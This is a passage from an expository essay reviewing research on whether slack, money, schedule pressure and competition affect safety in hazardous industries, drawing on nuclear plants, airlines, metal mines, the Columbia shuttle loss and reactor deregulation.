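Another analysis, of 58 plants, examined how utilities divided their spending on supervision and engineering. Plants that spent a larger share on operations and a smaller share on maintenance had fewer significant events and fewer violations. Marcus and Nichols suggest that operations staff have a broader view of the plant, while maintenance staff concentrate on particular equipment. But they accept that plants may shift money into maintenance supervision after something goes wrong, so the events could explain the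 spending.

To see what happened inside organisations, Marcus and Nichols compared two plants with the same reactor technology that had started producing power at about the same time. Experts regarded one, which the study calls Medallion Juncture, as among the few "world class" plants in the United States in the 1980s. The other, Peninsula Haven, was among the most troubled. They interviewed 24 members of the two management teams in 1992 and 1994, wrote a case study of each plant and asked people there to correct it.

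Before the cuts, Medallion Juncture spent much of its effort on problems that had not yet happened. Staff examined every major component at least once in each five-year cycle, including extra inspections that a supplier had called unnecessary. They fixed as many small faults as they could before each planned shutdown, so that less work would pile up during it. The plant had more than 40 people in its training department, and five of the first six people it had hired were still there. When something went wrong, a team from several departments investigated, and up to 100 colleagues had to read its report.

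Marcus and Nichols call this style "anticipation" and argue that it requires slack. Someone has to track and analyse small problems, and an organisation without people to spare for that will find out about the problems when they become large. They call the opposite style "resilience", which here means dealing with trouble after it appears. (In the five habits of Weick and his colleagues, resilience is a virtue.)

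Then the utility that owned Medallion Juncture told it to become a low-cost producer. Managers had to cut the budget by as much as 4% and looked for savings in overtime, travel, supplies and equipment. System engineers had more work and were no longer sure they could be as watchful as before. Managers scheduled one refuelling shutdown to be among the shortest in the plant's history and tried to plan all of it in advance. But unexpected work kept appearing, and staff had to make decisions on the spot.

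The plant also had an incident in which some of the people present noticed a problem but those in charge did not acknowledge it. The newer staff were less experienced than their predecessors and less inclined to speak up. The NRC sent a special investigation team, which was particularly concerned that someone had acted without a second check. Medallion Juncture responded with closer supervision, more self-checking and more controls on procedures and paperwork. Schulman had warned against this, but the study doesn't follow the plant long enough to show whether the controls worked.

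Peninsula Haven was already reacting to events before its own cuts. Its managers kept buying improvement programmes from consultants and seldom finished them. At one point staff wrote procedures on how to write procedures. The cuts then left the plant with fewer senior reactor operators, less time to retrain them and less money for preventive maintenance. During a shutdown, an operator made a mistake that severely damaged equipment in one reactor. Earlier studies at the plant had identified the risk of this mistake, and managers had promised to fix the problem but had not.

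This is why Marcus and Nichols put as much weight on how resources are used as on their amount. Peninsula Haven paid for plenty of advice but got little safety from it. Owning backups doesn't guarantee safety either. At the pesticide plant in Bhopal, at least seven backup systems that counted as extra capacity on paper, including the refrigeration and the alarms, were out of operation before the gas leak of 1984.

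The main weakness of the comparison is that other things changed along with the budget. Medallion Juncture's equipment was wearing out, its experienced staff were ageing and leaving, and its relations with the regulator were getting worse. A budget cut of up to 4% seems small next to these changes. Marcus and Nichols acknowledge them and describe the study as exploratory. They also point out that they relied on interviewees' perceptions, that outsiders may have misunderstood some of what they heard, and that plants with such extreme reputations are unlike most others. Neither facility had an accident that harmed the public, so the study gives evidence that a plant with less slack works differently, but weaker evidence that it causes more harm.

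### Did slack cause the good records?

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues also object, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), that the Berkeley group chose its organisations for their good records. This matters because the field studies could suggest general rules that cannot both be true. Someone who had visited only the carriers might conclude that rapid turnover makes hazardous work safer, while someone who had visited only Medallion Juncture would probably conclude that keeping the same people for decades does.

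Marcus and Nichols similarly complained that, in the wider dispute, researchers who thought accidents were inevitable studied accidents, while those who believed in reliable organisations studied reliable organisations. Comparisons across ordinary organisations remained scarce. Bourrier compared five nuclear plants, including Diablo Canyon, and found that staff often departed from the written rules at some plants but rarely at others. She attributes the difference to how each plant organised its work, but she did not measure slack.

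The shortened training on the carrier and the budget cut at Medallion Juncture are less vulnerable to this objection, because in both cases the researchers saw what changed when an organisation lost training time or funding. These two cases are stronger evidence than any list of features that safe organisations share, though they are not proof.

If an organisation loses the HRO label as soon as it has an accident, no accident can count against the claim that HROs are safe. For example, the submarine *Greeneville* hit a Japanese fishing boat after two of its crew failed to question their commander. Karlene Roberts wrote in a 2003 newsletter from APSF, an American foundation for safety in anaesthesia, that the submarine's culture had gone from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours".

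Leveson and colleagues also argue that the Berkeley organisations worked under unusually favourable conditions. Their staff understood the technology almost completely, and it changed slowly. Air traffic control, for example, had stayed essentially the same for 30 years. Aircraft carriers in peacetime had few goals that conflicted with safety. Funding was fairly steady because the organisations belonged to the federal government or to a large, profitable utility, and none had to compete with a cheaper rival for customers. These conditions make slack easier to keep, and may themselves explain much of the organisations' safety.

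The field studies contradict some of this criticism. Rochlin and colleagues describe how jet aircraft and angled decks forced carrier crews to relearn their procedures at sea after 1946, and mention constant pressure on the Navy's budget. At Diablo Canyon, safety conflicted with revenue every time someone halted a refuelling. The criticism is strongest for peacetime flight operations, where safe launching and landing was most of the job.

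People with the authority to stop work can use it safely only if the rest of the system is designed to allow for stopping. This limit was not apparent on aircraft carriers. The sky around the ship is usually almost empty, so a sailor who waves off a landing moves the aircraft to a safer state. Leveson and colleagues contrast this with busy airports, where pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to planes taking off from a crossing runway.

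They are also sceptical of spare equipment, because duplicates protect against random breakdowns but not against design mistakes. The space shuttle *Challenger* had a second rubber seal behind the first in its booster joints. Confidence in this backup contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather, and both seals failed. The *Mars Polar Lander* crashed in 1999 although every part worked as specified, because its software registered the vibration of the unfolding legs as a landing and shut down the engines. A third leg sensor would not have helped, but an engineer with time to study how the legs and the software interacted might have prevented the crash. The objection therefore applies more to duplicate parts than to time slack.

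The political scientist Scott Sagan had started the public dispute in 1993 with *The Limits of Safety*, a history of near misses with American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of dangerous incidents, some of which the safeguards had caused, even though the forces handling the weapons seemed likely to meet the HRO researchers' conditions for safety. They had money, discipline and many layers of backup. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and set off a sabotage alarm. A wiring fault at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the signal into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

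No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and Leveson and colleagues observe that readers can interpret Sagan's cases as evidence of either luck or good defences. The cases still show that faults interacted despite ample resources.

La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that Sagan had set up a contest where none existed. He regarded the Berkeley work as a continuation of Perrow's. Perrow rejected this reconciliation and suspected the researchers of having "gone native", meaning that they had grown too close to the organisations they studied to judge them. The researchers' defenders can answer that Perrow and Sagan worked mainly from documents written after something had gone wrong, which reveal little about ordinary operations.

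Gene Rochlin came to think the name "high-reliability organisation" was unfortunate because it implied that the research group had measured performance against an absolute standard. He would have preferred "reliability-seeking". He also said that the purpose of the research had not been to make things work better. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, a later retrospective, the group had never attributed reliability purely to redundancy, controls or technology, and also considered people's habits of mind important.

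These replies work for a project meant to describe how unusual organisations operate, but they are less convincing as a defence of its conclusions about resources. In 1987 Rochlin and colleagues wrote that they had identified "causal factors" behind the carriers' performance, and inferred that the Navy needed a certain minimum budget to keep its carriers safe. To support that inference, they needed to compare carriers with different amounts of training and staff, but the only such comparison they reported was the one ship that lost two weeks.

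## Do accidents rise when money or time runs short?

The researchers who studied aircraft carriers and power plants could rarely watch an organisation lose its slack. Economists have instead compared the injury and accident records of many companies as their finances changed. Most workplace injuries are sprains, cuts and falls, so a low injury rate does not prove that a company is good at preventing explosions. But injuries, unlike disasters, happen often enough to compare across companies and years.

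### Debt and cash

A company that is short of money can put off replacing worn machines, cut training or leave safety jobs vacant. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, give the example of the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people. American investigators partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve, at a time when BP was under pressure to cut costs.

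Cohn and Wardlaw tested whether this pattern is general by matching injury records from a government survey with the accounts of 2,251 American companies from 2002 to 2009. They had more than 43,000 records, each covering one workplace for one year, with an average of about four injuries per 100 employees. They measured financial strain mainly by debt, because interest payments use up cash and existing debts make it harder to borrow more.

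The study compared each workplace with itself in other years, so that steel mills were not compared with offices, and adjusted for trends in its industry and state. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation, here 22% of the company's assets), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. Debt in later years did not predict injuries in earlier ones, so the cost of injuries probably did not cause the debt.

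These companies may still have changed in other ways at the same time. For example, a company that borrows to expand may also hire inexperienced workers. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this pattern disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, so it may reflect lasting differences between companies, such as better management. They also mention an earlier study that found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, but its sample was small and it didn't count injuries.

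They then looked for events that changed how much cash some companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. They paired each affected workplace with a similar unaffected one and compared how the two injury rates changed.

| Event | Companies affected | Estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-off American tax cut on foreign profits, 2004 | Those with profits abroad | 8.7% fewer injuries | Result is less certain when the pairs come from the same industry |
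| The credit freeze of 2007–08 | Those with large debts falling due | 11.9% fewer injuries | The paired workplaces were already on different trends |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Oil companies, counting only their workplaces outside oil | 8.4% fewer injuries | Only 19 oil companies |

These percentages are for a very large change in cash flow, almost 15% of a company's assets. The foreign profits in the tax case were worth only about 4% of assets on average, and injuries at the affected workplaces fell by about 2.4% compared with the others. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that the three tests have different weaknesses, so a rival explanation would have to produce the same result three times by coincidence. This is reasonable, though none of the tests would be convincing alone.

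A company can spend money on safety equipment, such as synthetic-fibre hoisting cables, which recoil less than steel ones when they snap. It can also pay for time spent on safety. If workers spend an afternoon on a safety committee, the company has to hire extra people or pay overtime to keep production steady. It is impossible to tell from the injury data which kind of spending made the difference.

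### Airline profits

Airlines are closer to the organisations in the reliability studies, because a serious failure can kill hundreds of people. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident rates of 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins, the share of revenue left after running costs but before interest and tax. An increase in margin of 7.6 percentage points, or one standard deviation, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

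Rose used the previous year's profits, so the cost of an accident could not have lowered the profits used to predict it. The relationship between profits and accidents was stronger when she compared each airline with its own long-run average. This makes it less likely that the relationship arose only because some airlines had managers who were good at both profit and safety. Her result is consistent with the earlier finding that low profits at nuclear utilities tended to come before safety problems.

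The effect came mainly from the smaller airlines. Among the six largest, profit was not clearly related to accidents, perhaps because they could borrow more easily or because regulators watched them more closely. If so, profit matters most for safety at companies with no other source of money and little outside supervision.

Accidents are so rare that these estimates are imprecise. Airlines in the sample averaged about 1.3 accidents a year, and a fatal one about every six years. The main result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Rose therefore also examined less serious incidents at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit went with 4–8% fewer incidents. The largest airlines reported slightly more incidents when they were more profitable, but careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents.

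A later study found that airlines were most likely to have accidents when their results were very close to their profit targets. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates* describes the research, in which Peter Madsen studied 133 American airlines that had 915 accidents between 1990 and 2007. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that results were above or below the target, which complicates the idea that poor airlines are dangerous and rich ones safe. Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents.

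The airlines furthest below their targets were not the least safe, as they should have been if a lack of money were the main danger. Madsen's explanation is that people take risks to reach a goal, often without realising it. An airline far below its target may have little reason to cut corners this year, because doing so would not be enough to reach it. But Madsen judged airlines against their own recent performance, which may not have been their managers' goal.

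### Just meeting a forecast

Stock analysts publish forecasts of a company's profits, so outsiders can see whether the company reached this target. Missing it can be expensive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* reports that eBay's shares fell by 22% after its quarterly profit was one cent per share below the forecast.

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) used these forecasts to look for the effects of pressure. It compared companies that met or just beat the forecast with companies that missed it or beat it comfortably, using 35,350 yearly injury records from the workplaces of 868 American companies between 2002 and 2011. Injury rates were 5–15% higher in the first group, and about 12% higher on average. According to the public health blog The Pump Handle, about one worker in 24 was injured in that group, compared with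 one in 27 at the other companies.

The injuries were associated with two changes that managers can make quickly. Some companies cut spending that they could postpone, which may have included training and supervision, and some got more work out of each employee. The extra work reduces time slack, because a faster pace leaves less time for precautions and longer hours leave less for rest. This is therefore some of the most direct evidence that losing time slack causes harm.

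The link was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries raised a company's insurance costs more, and among companies with many government contracts, which can lose business over a bad safety record. Managers in all these settings had more to lose from an injury, which supports the view that they were trading safety against profit, even if they did not think of it that way.

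Caskey and Ozel could not observe the pressure itself. Some companies meet a forecast by luck, while others push their staff hard and still miss it. Both kinds end up in the wrong group, which probably makes the measured difference too small. A rush of orders that raised both profits and injuries is an unlikely explanation, because the companies that comfortably beat their forecasts should then have had the most injuries, and they did not.

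Attention from analysts may also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, by Bradley, Mao and Zhang, finds lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow. These companies also invest more in safety and are more likely to link the chief executive's pay to it. Both results could be true if scrutiny discourages neglect in general, while a forecast just within reach tempts managers to push harder for a few weeks.

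### Metal mines when prices rise

Companies often have less spare time when they have more money, which makes it hard to tell which one affects safety. A company with poor sales is short of money but its machines may stand idle for part of the week, while in a boom it has plenty of money and no idle machines. This may explain why older research seemed contradictory, with individual companies tending to be safer when they were profitable but injuries across whole economies rising during booms.

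Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found a way to separate the two in American metal mines. In their model, the number of accidents, A, depends on output q, safety training T and safety equipment E. Faster production causes accidents, while training and equipment prevent them. Training takes workers away from production, so more output means less training. Equipment costs money but no working time. The company chooses its output and equipment to maximise

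pq − κA − RE

where p is the price of the metal, κ is what each accident costs the company, and R is what each unit of equipment costs it. The best level of output satisfies

p = κ × (extra accidents from one more unit of output)

Some of the extra accidents come from faster work and others from lost training. Suppose an accident costs the company $100,000 and a tonne of metal sells for $1,000. The company will expand production until the next tonne would add a 1% chance of an accident. If the price rises to $1,500, it will accept a 1.5% chance.

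A higher price also improves the company's finances and makes borrowing cheaper, so R falls and the company buys more equipment, which reduces accidents. In theory, then, accidents could rise or fall overall. In the basic model, extra cash without a higher price reduces accidents. In a more complicated version, better equipment also makes fast work less dangerous, so the company may work faster. Rasmussen expected people to use up extra safety margins in much this way.

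To test the model, Charles and colleagues matched prices for 16 metals from 1983 to 2015 with the quarterly records that every American mine must send to the safety regulator. This gave them 37,325 observations, each for one mine in one quarter. The method requires that no single mine can influence the world price, and American mines supplied less than 10% of world output for every metal except molybdenum. When the Soviet Union broke up, for instance, Russia sold large amounts of aluminium abroad, and the price fell for reasons unrelated to safety in American mines.

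After the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, the mine's total working hours rose by 0.33% and its injuries by 0.14%. The estimated injury rate, which adjusts for hours, rose by 0.15%. By that estimate, a 50% price rise would increase the rate by about 6%. Future prices were unrelated to current injuries, as one would expect if prices were the cause.

Injuries that are hard to hide, such as those from a sudden accident, also rose when prices were high. This suggests that more accidents happened, although workers may also report more injuries at such times because they are less afraid of losing their jobs. Injuries serious enough to cause death, disability or days off work rose too, but by only 0.05%. New workers accounted for much of the increase. Injuries to people with less than six months at the mine rose about three times as fast as injuries to longer-serving workers.

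The number of injuries clearly rises with the price, but it is less certain that injuries per hour do. If hours rise by 0.33% and injuries by 0.14%, injuries per hour should fall, not rise as reported. The discrepancy probably comes from quarters with no injuries. Zero has no logarithm, so Charles and colleagues added a small amount to each figure before taking logarithms. A mine that goes from no injuries to one then counts as a very large increase, and longer hours make that one injury more likely even if each hour is as safe as before.

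Safety inspections provide evidence that doesn't rely on injury counts. After a 1% price rise, inspectors found 0.13% more violations on routine visits. High-negligence violations, where the mine's operator was in a position to know about the danger and had no excuse, rose by 0.05%. A busier mine may give inspectors more to find, but the rise in high-negligence violations suggests that managers were also letting known problems continue.

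### Extra cash without a higher price

Some mining companies own mines that produce different metals. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine, a rise in the price of silver brings in cash that head office can spend at the gold mine, even though an hour of digging there is worth no more than before. Charles and colleagues studied 336 mines of this kind, owned by 79 companies.

| A 1% price rise in | Cash available to the mine | Value of an hour's output at the mine | Injuries at the mine |
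|---|---|---|---|
| The mine's own metal | Higher | Higher | 0.12% more |
| Other metals that the company mines | Higher | Unchanged | 0.021% fewer |
| A random metal that the company does not mine | Unchanged | Unchanged | No change |

Injuries fell by about as much when the other mines were in different counties, so companies were probably not just moving miners to wherever prices were high. The 0.021% figure is not directly comparable with the 0.12% figure, because the researchers did not know how much of the extra cash reached each mine.

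This comparison separates financial slack from time slack. A mine that digs $10,000 worth of ore an hour would delay $20,000 of sales if it stopped for two hours while a crew checked the roof. If the ore price doubled, the same check would delay $40,000 of sales, even though the mine would have more money. If head office instead gave the mine $1 million and the price stayed the same, the check would still delay $20,000 of sales. The mine can dig the ore after the check, so the delay matters most when managers expect a high price to fall again soon.

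An organisation can spend money to get more time for checks if production can continue during them. A mine, for example, can hire a second inspector to examine spare equipment while the first is underground. If the machines have to stop during the check, more inspectors may shorten the stop, but each remaining minute still costs as much in lost production.

This comparison does not fully separate the effect of money from the effect of time. Charles and colleagues mention that a company might respond to a high silver price by moving safety managers from the silver mine to the gold mine, where their time is now worth more. The gold mine would then gain staff time as well as cash. Injuries also fell within one quarter, which is a short time for buying large equipment, although simple items such as cables can arrive in weeks.

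High prices can also increase danger without anyone skipping a check, because they make it profitable to dig in unstable ground. Injuries rose by 0.19% at underground mines and 0.11% at surface mines, where the limits of the pit are set in advance. This difference is only weakly supported, but it fits the idea that part of the increase comes from riskier work. More than two-thirds of the mines in the price data were gold mines, so other metals had less influence on the results.

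### A rich company in a boom

In the model, a company with large reserves copes worse with a boom than a poor one, even though it can afford both production and safety. A higher price helps a poor company somewhat, because the extra money lets it buy equipment it could not afford before. A rich company could already afford the equipment, so the higher price mainly raises the cost of stopping work.

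Charles and colleagues tested this by comparing companies that own several mines, which can move cash between them, with companies that own only one. A 1% rise in a mine's own price increased injuries by 0.164% at companies with several mines and by 0.074% at companies with one. If the two groups responded alike, a gap this large would appear by chance about 6% of the time. Owning several mines is also a rough sign of wealth, and larger companies may differ in other ways.

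The tentative prediction is that, in a boom, a rich company will keep paying for safety measures that let production continue, such as better equipment and more safety staff, but will become more reluctant to interrupt production. A safety budget that grows every year would not show whether this is happening, but records of how often work stops, and for how long, might. A wealthy AI company with fast-growing sales could face the same temptation, though mining data cannot show whether it does.

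The findings on debt and on high prices can both be true. Injuries fell in Cohn and Wardlaw's tests, where windfalls brought in cash without making an hour of production more valuable at the workplaces they studied. Injuries also fell at the gold mine, where the silver price had a similar effect. Charles and colleagues suggest that regulators might enforce safety rules more strictly when demand is high, since companies then gain most from breaking them.

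### Schedule pressure and the space shuttle

Statistics like these show little about what managers do when a deadline conflicts with a warning. The investigation report on the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* describes such a conflict in detail. *Columbia* broke up over the United States on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing.

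The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the problem to the first shuttle flight in 1981. The design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, but debris damaged the shuttle on every flight. After enough safe landings, engineers and managers came to regard the damage as a repair job between flights rather than a threat to the crew, which is the kind of drift Rasmussen described.

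In October 2002, three months before *Columbia*'s last launch, a large piece of foam came off the same part of the tank and hit one of the booster rockets. A group that reviewed the photographs recommended classifying the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required NASA to solve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before flying again. Managers had used this classification for every earlier loss from that part that they knew about, but this time they refused. They asked for a report on the cause by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline then slipped until after *Columbia*'s planned return.

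NASA was trying to deliver Node 2, a part of the International Space Station, by early 2004. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described "intense schedule pressure driven by an artificial requirement" to meet that date. The board wrote that the White House and Congress had in effect put NASA on probation (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2003). If the agency missed its schedule or budget, it risked losing the chance to finish the station as planned. Managers dismissed suggestions that the date would be difficult to meet.

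The board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, said that every NASA manager denied there was any pressure and every ordinary worker reported a lot of it, according to *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003). A screen saver counted down to the launch date. At a press conference transcribed by SpaceRef, another board member said that such things could raise morale but also become a subtle form of pressure. Anyone checking whether an organisation is short of time should therefore ask its workers as well as its managers.

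The schedule was only part of the explanation. The shuttle's budget had been shrinking since the end of the Cold War, and managers sincerely believed that foam could not seriously damage the shuttle, a belief much older than the Node 2 deadline. NASA might have flown in November 2002 even without the deadline, but the deadline made it harder to wait for the report.

The commission that investigated NASA's earlier loss of the shuttle *Challenger*, in 1986, also criticised the pressure to fly more often. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that during that inquiry, the manager of the shuttle programme cited the handling of foam damage as an example of how well NASA managed risk.

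Two accidents preceded by schedule pressure are weaker evidence that such pressure is dangerous than they seem. Investigators study launches that went wrong, so they learn how many of those were hurried. To measure the danger, they would also need to know how many hurried launches went well.

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 launches, 800 of them under heavy pressure, and one in 100 fails whether or not there is pressure. Investigators will find that eight of the ten accidents happened under pressure, although it caused none of them. If pressure instead doubles the risk to one in 50, they will find that 16 of 18 accidents happened under pressure, which caused eight of them. The accident reports would look much the same in both cases. In the second case, 784 of the 800 launches under pressure would still end safely.

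After the space shuttle Columbia was lost, investigators checked old photographs and found that foam had come off the same part of the tank on seven of the 72 shuttle flights with good enough pictures. One of the seven, Columbia's last, ended in disaster. Nobody had kept a comparable record of how rushed each of the 113 flights was, so we can't work out how many rushed flights ended the same way.

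## Can competition and efficiency make hazardous work safer?

Workers tend to get hurt more often when their employer runs short of money, but a company sheltered from competition isn't necessarily safe. It can waste its money, and its managers may lose little when equipment breaks down. American nuclear power allows a comparison, because around 2000 about half of the country's reactors passed from sheltered owners to competing ones, while the rest stayed with sheltered owners.

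### Reactors that changed hands

For about four decades, regulated utilities ran the American nuclear industry. Regulators let them charge prices that covered their costs plus a profit, so customers usually paid for extra staff and equipment. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold reactors to independent companies that had to sell power at the market price. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety, while others expected better management to improve it.

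Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested these predictions with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the reactors that were sold go from ten incidents a year to five, while the others go from ten to seven. The method attributes only the extra fall of two to the sales. It assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the sales. If utilities sold the reactors that were about to improve anyway, the method would overstate the effect of the sales.

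Hausman used four measures of safety: initiating events (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction), fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' radiation exposure. All four fell at the sold reactors compared with the others. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

The sold reactors also produced more electricity, which gave faults more time to appear. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, estimate that operating efficiency rose by 10 percentage points, mostly because shutdowns were shorter. According to a summary in Benson (2019), *Unbundling the Atom*, the extra power was worth about $2.5 billion a year, and higher spending on operations and equipment offset about 14% of that. The new owners therefore became more efficient by getting more power from the reactors, not by spending less on them. This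 makes the sales limited evidence about slack, since a company could have kept its maintenance staff and still counted as more efficient.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of initiating events. After correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods, they found much smaller and less significant effects. The effect was consistently insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only the years before 2008. The estimated benefit of competition is therefore fragile, because it depends on two years of data. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*, in the same volume of the journal.

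Neither side found that the sales made reactors less safe, but it is uncertain whether the sales made them safer. Because incidents are rare, a small deterioration would be hard to detect, so the data rule out a large increase in incidents more firmly than a slight one. Even so, the result is some evidence against the view that competition erodes safety within a few years.

Benson's study compared reactors worldwide and found that market reforms were associated with large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada, but with small gains or none elsewhere. Reliability here means the share of time a reactor can run, which is not the same as safety. The difference between countries suggests that the American results depended on more than competition.

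The reactors had also gone through a slow approval process long before they were sold. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) studied how long American regulators took to review each reactor's operating licence. Reviews averaged 21 months for reactors licensed before a 1971 court ruling that required fuller environmental assessments, and 46 months for those under review at the time. A 1% longer review was associated with 0.4% fewer low-level safety incidents once the reactor was running. If that relationship held over a larger range, doubling the review time would be associated with about a quarter fewer incidents.

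Benson says the data cannot establish cause and effect. Utilities that faced long reviews may have differed in other ways, and the incidents are minor. But a plant can have both productive friction before it opens and competition afterwards, as the sold reactors did.

### When a shutdown costs more than a check

Hausman attributes the improvement to the owners' incentive to avoid losing revenue. A working reactor produces electricity much more cheaply than the coal and gas plants it competes with, so an owner paid the market price loses a large profit each day of an unplanned shutdown. A utility that can charge customers for its costs has less to lose. The new owners therefore had a reason to improve maintenance, which would raise both output and safety.

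This seems to contradict the evidence from metal mines, where injuries rose when an hour of production became more valuable. A simple calculation can reconcile them. Suppose a check stops production for h hours and has a probability p of preventing a failure. The failure would stop production for D hours and cost the company a further H dollars, for example in compensation. If an hour of production is worth v dollars, the check pays for itself when

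p × (D + H/v) > h

As v rises, H/v shrinks, and the decision depends more on how long the failure would stop production. At a reactor, a four-hour check with a one in 50 chance of preventing a 20-day shutdown avoids 9.6 hours of shutdown on average, so it is worth doing however high the price of electricity goes.

Suppose a 12-minute check at a mine has a one in 50 chance of preventing an injury that would stop work for two hours and cost the company $100,000. If an hour's ore is worth $10,000, the check saves the equivalent of about 14 minutes of production on average, so it is just worth doing. If the ore doubles in value, the check saves only about eight minutes, and a company that considers only profit will skip it. Competition should therefore favour precautions against faults that halt production, but it may discourage those against harm that does not.

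A disaster would also halt production, but it may be too unlikely to affect the company's calculation. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $100 billion accident by one in 50,000. It saves society $2 million a year on average. If the company can lose at most $4 billion, because its liability is limited or it would go bankrupt, the measure saves it only $80,000 a year. American law limits what nuclear operators must pay. In *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell (1987) put the cover that plants had to maintain at about $660 million.

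Hausman accepts that this makes private incentives inadequate, and that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. Minor incidents are a useful substitute measure only if they rise and fall with that risk. The revenue argument also depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, since otherwise an owner could keep earning money from a reactor with a known fault. The argument may not hold for a plant that is about to close, because an owner with no future profits to protect has little reason to pay for repairs.

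### Airlines, railways and British reactors

Before most of the American sales, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted to know what had happened when other hazardous industries opened to competition. For *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, Bier, Joosten and colleagues (2001) reviewed published research and interviewed managers, regulators and union representatives. In all three industries they studied, governments removed economic controls but kept safety rules.

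| Industry | How companies economised | Safety afterwards | What else may have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| American airlines | Longer intervals between engine overhauls | Accident rates kept falling | Better engines, flight simulators and cockpit automation |
| American railways | About half the jobs cut | Fewer derailments and collisions | Freedom to close unprofitable lines, and a more active safety regulator |
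| British nuclear power | Large staff cuts and more contractors | Closer attention to reliability, but concerns about lost expertise | Subsidies, and a regulator that prepared in advance |

American airlines were unusually well protected until 1978. A federal board set fares on the assumption that airlines would fill 55% of their seats and earn a 12% return, and between 1950 and 1974 it refused every application from new airlines to offer scheduled domestic flights. If slack were enough to make flying safe, removing this protection should have made flying less safe.

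In the first six years after airline deregulation, the rate of accidents caused by equipment failure was less than a third of what it had been. Airlines waited longer between engine overhauls, but engines did not fail more often. Some of the earlier maintenance was probably unnecessary, and some may have done harm, because mechanics can make a mistake every time they open an engine.

In the later years, equipment-related accidents rose by about half, and pilot error caused accidents twice as often in 1986–88 as in 1979–85, though both rates stayed below their pre-deregulation levels. Air travel had grown so fast that airlines ran short of experienced pilots. In 1986, 13% of new pilots at major airlines had flown for fewer than 2,000 hours, compared with almost none two years earlier. The industry may have been using up experience it had built before deregulation, and the capability trap would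 predict this kind of delayed harm.

Eastern Airlines, which was short of money and in dispute with its unions, paid a $9.5 million fine for maintenance violations in 1985 and 1986, and some of its staff falsified records. Meanwhile, the government had cut the number of aviation inspectors by about a fifth just as their work increased.

Railways moved money from labour to equipment. They spent about five times as much each year on track maintenance, partly because they no longer had to run unprofitable routes. Accidents related to track condition fell the most. But federal investigators named inadequate staffing and fatigue as contributing factors in several major accidents. An organisation can evidently cut one kind of slack and become safer overall if it spends the savings on the main cause of its accidents.

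In Britain, some planned layoffs at nuclear plants went ahead even though the expected fall in workload had not happened. Regulators worried about losing long-serving staff who knew the plants, and began requiring operators to assess the effects on safety before making major staff cuts.

Bier and colleagues concluded that competition is compatible with a reasonable safety record, especially where safety also improves productivity. They were more worried about the size and speed of the changes. Bier told edie, in *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*, that "the rate of change with deregulation can create safety problems", particularly during a transition. After a merger or rapid layoffs, people may not know who is responsible for a task, and the person who used to notice when it wasn't done may have left. Becoming lean may therefore be dangerous,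 even if the organisation is safe once it has settled down.

### Investors as watchdogs

Companies that compete for investors' money face scrutiny as well as pressure. Bradley and colleagues studied 31,336 yearly records from American workplaces and found fewer injuries at companies that more stock analysts follow. The injury rate was 16.4% lower at a company with many analysts (the 75th percentile) than at one with few (the 25th), even after the researchers adjusted for whether managers were trying to meet a profit forecast.

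Analysts might prefer to cover well-run companies, so the researchers also looked at companies that lost analysts because a brokerage closed or merged. Injury rates at their workplaces became 33.2% higher than at similar workplaces whose companies had lost none. This increase supports the idea that scrutiny protects workers, but its size is harder to believe. One brokerage's closure can remove only its own analysts, yet the estimated effect is twice that of moving from few analysts to many.

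Abdulsalam's *Do Financial Analysts Influence Employee Treatment?* also used brokerage mergers, but found that companies treated their employees better after losing analysts. Employee treatment covers more than injuries, so both results could be correct, but together they make it risky to assume that more scrutiny is always good for staff.

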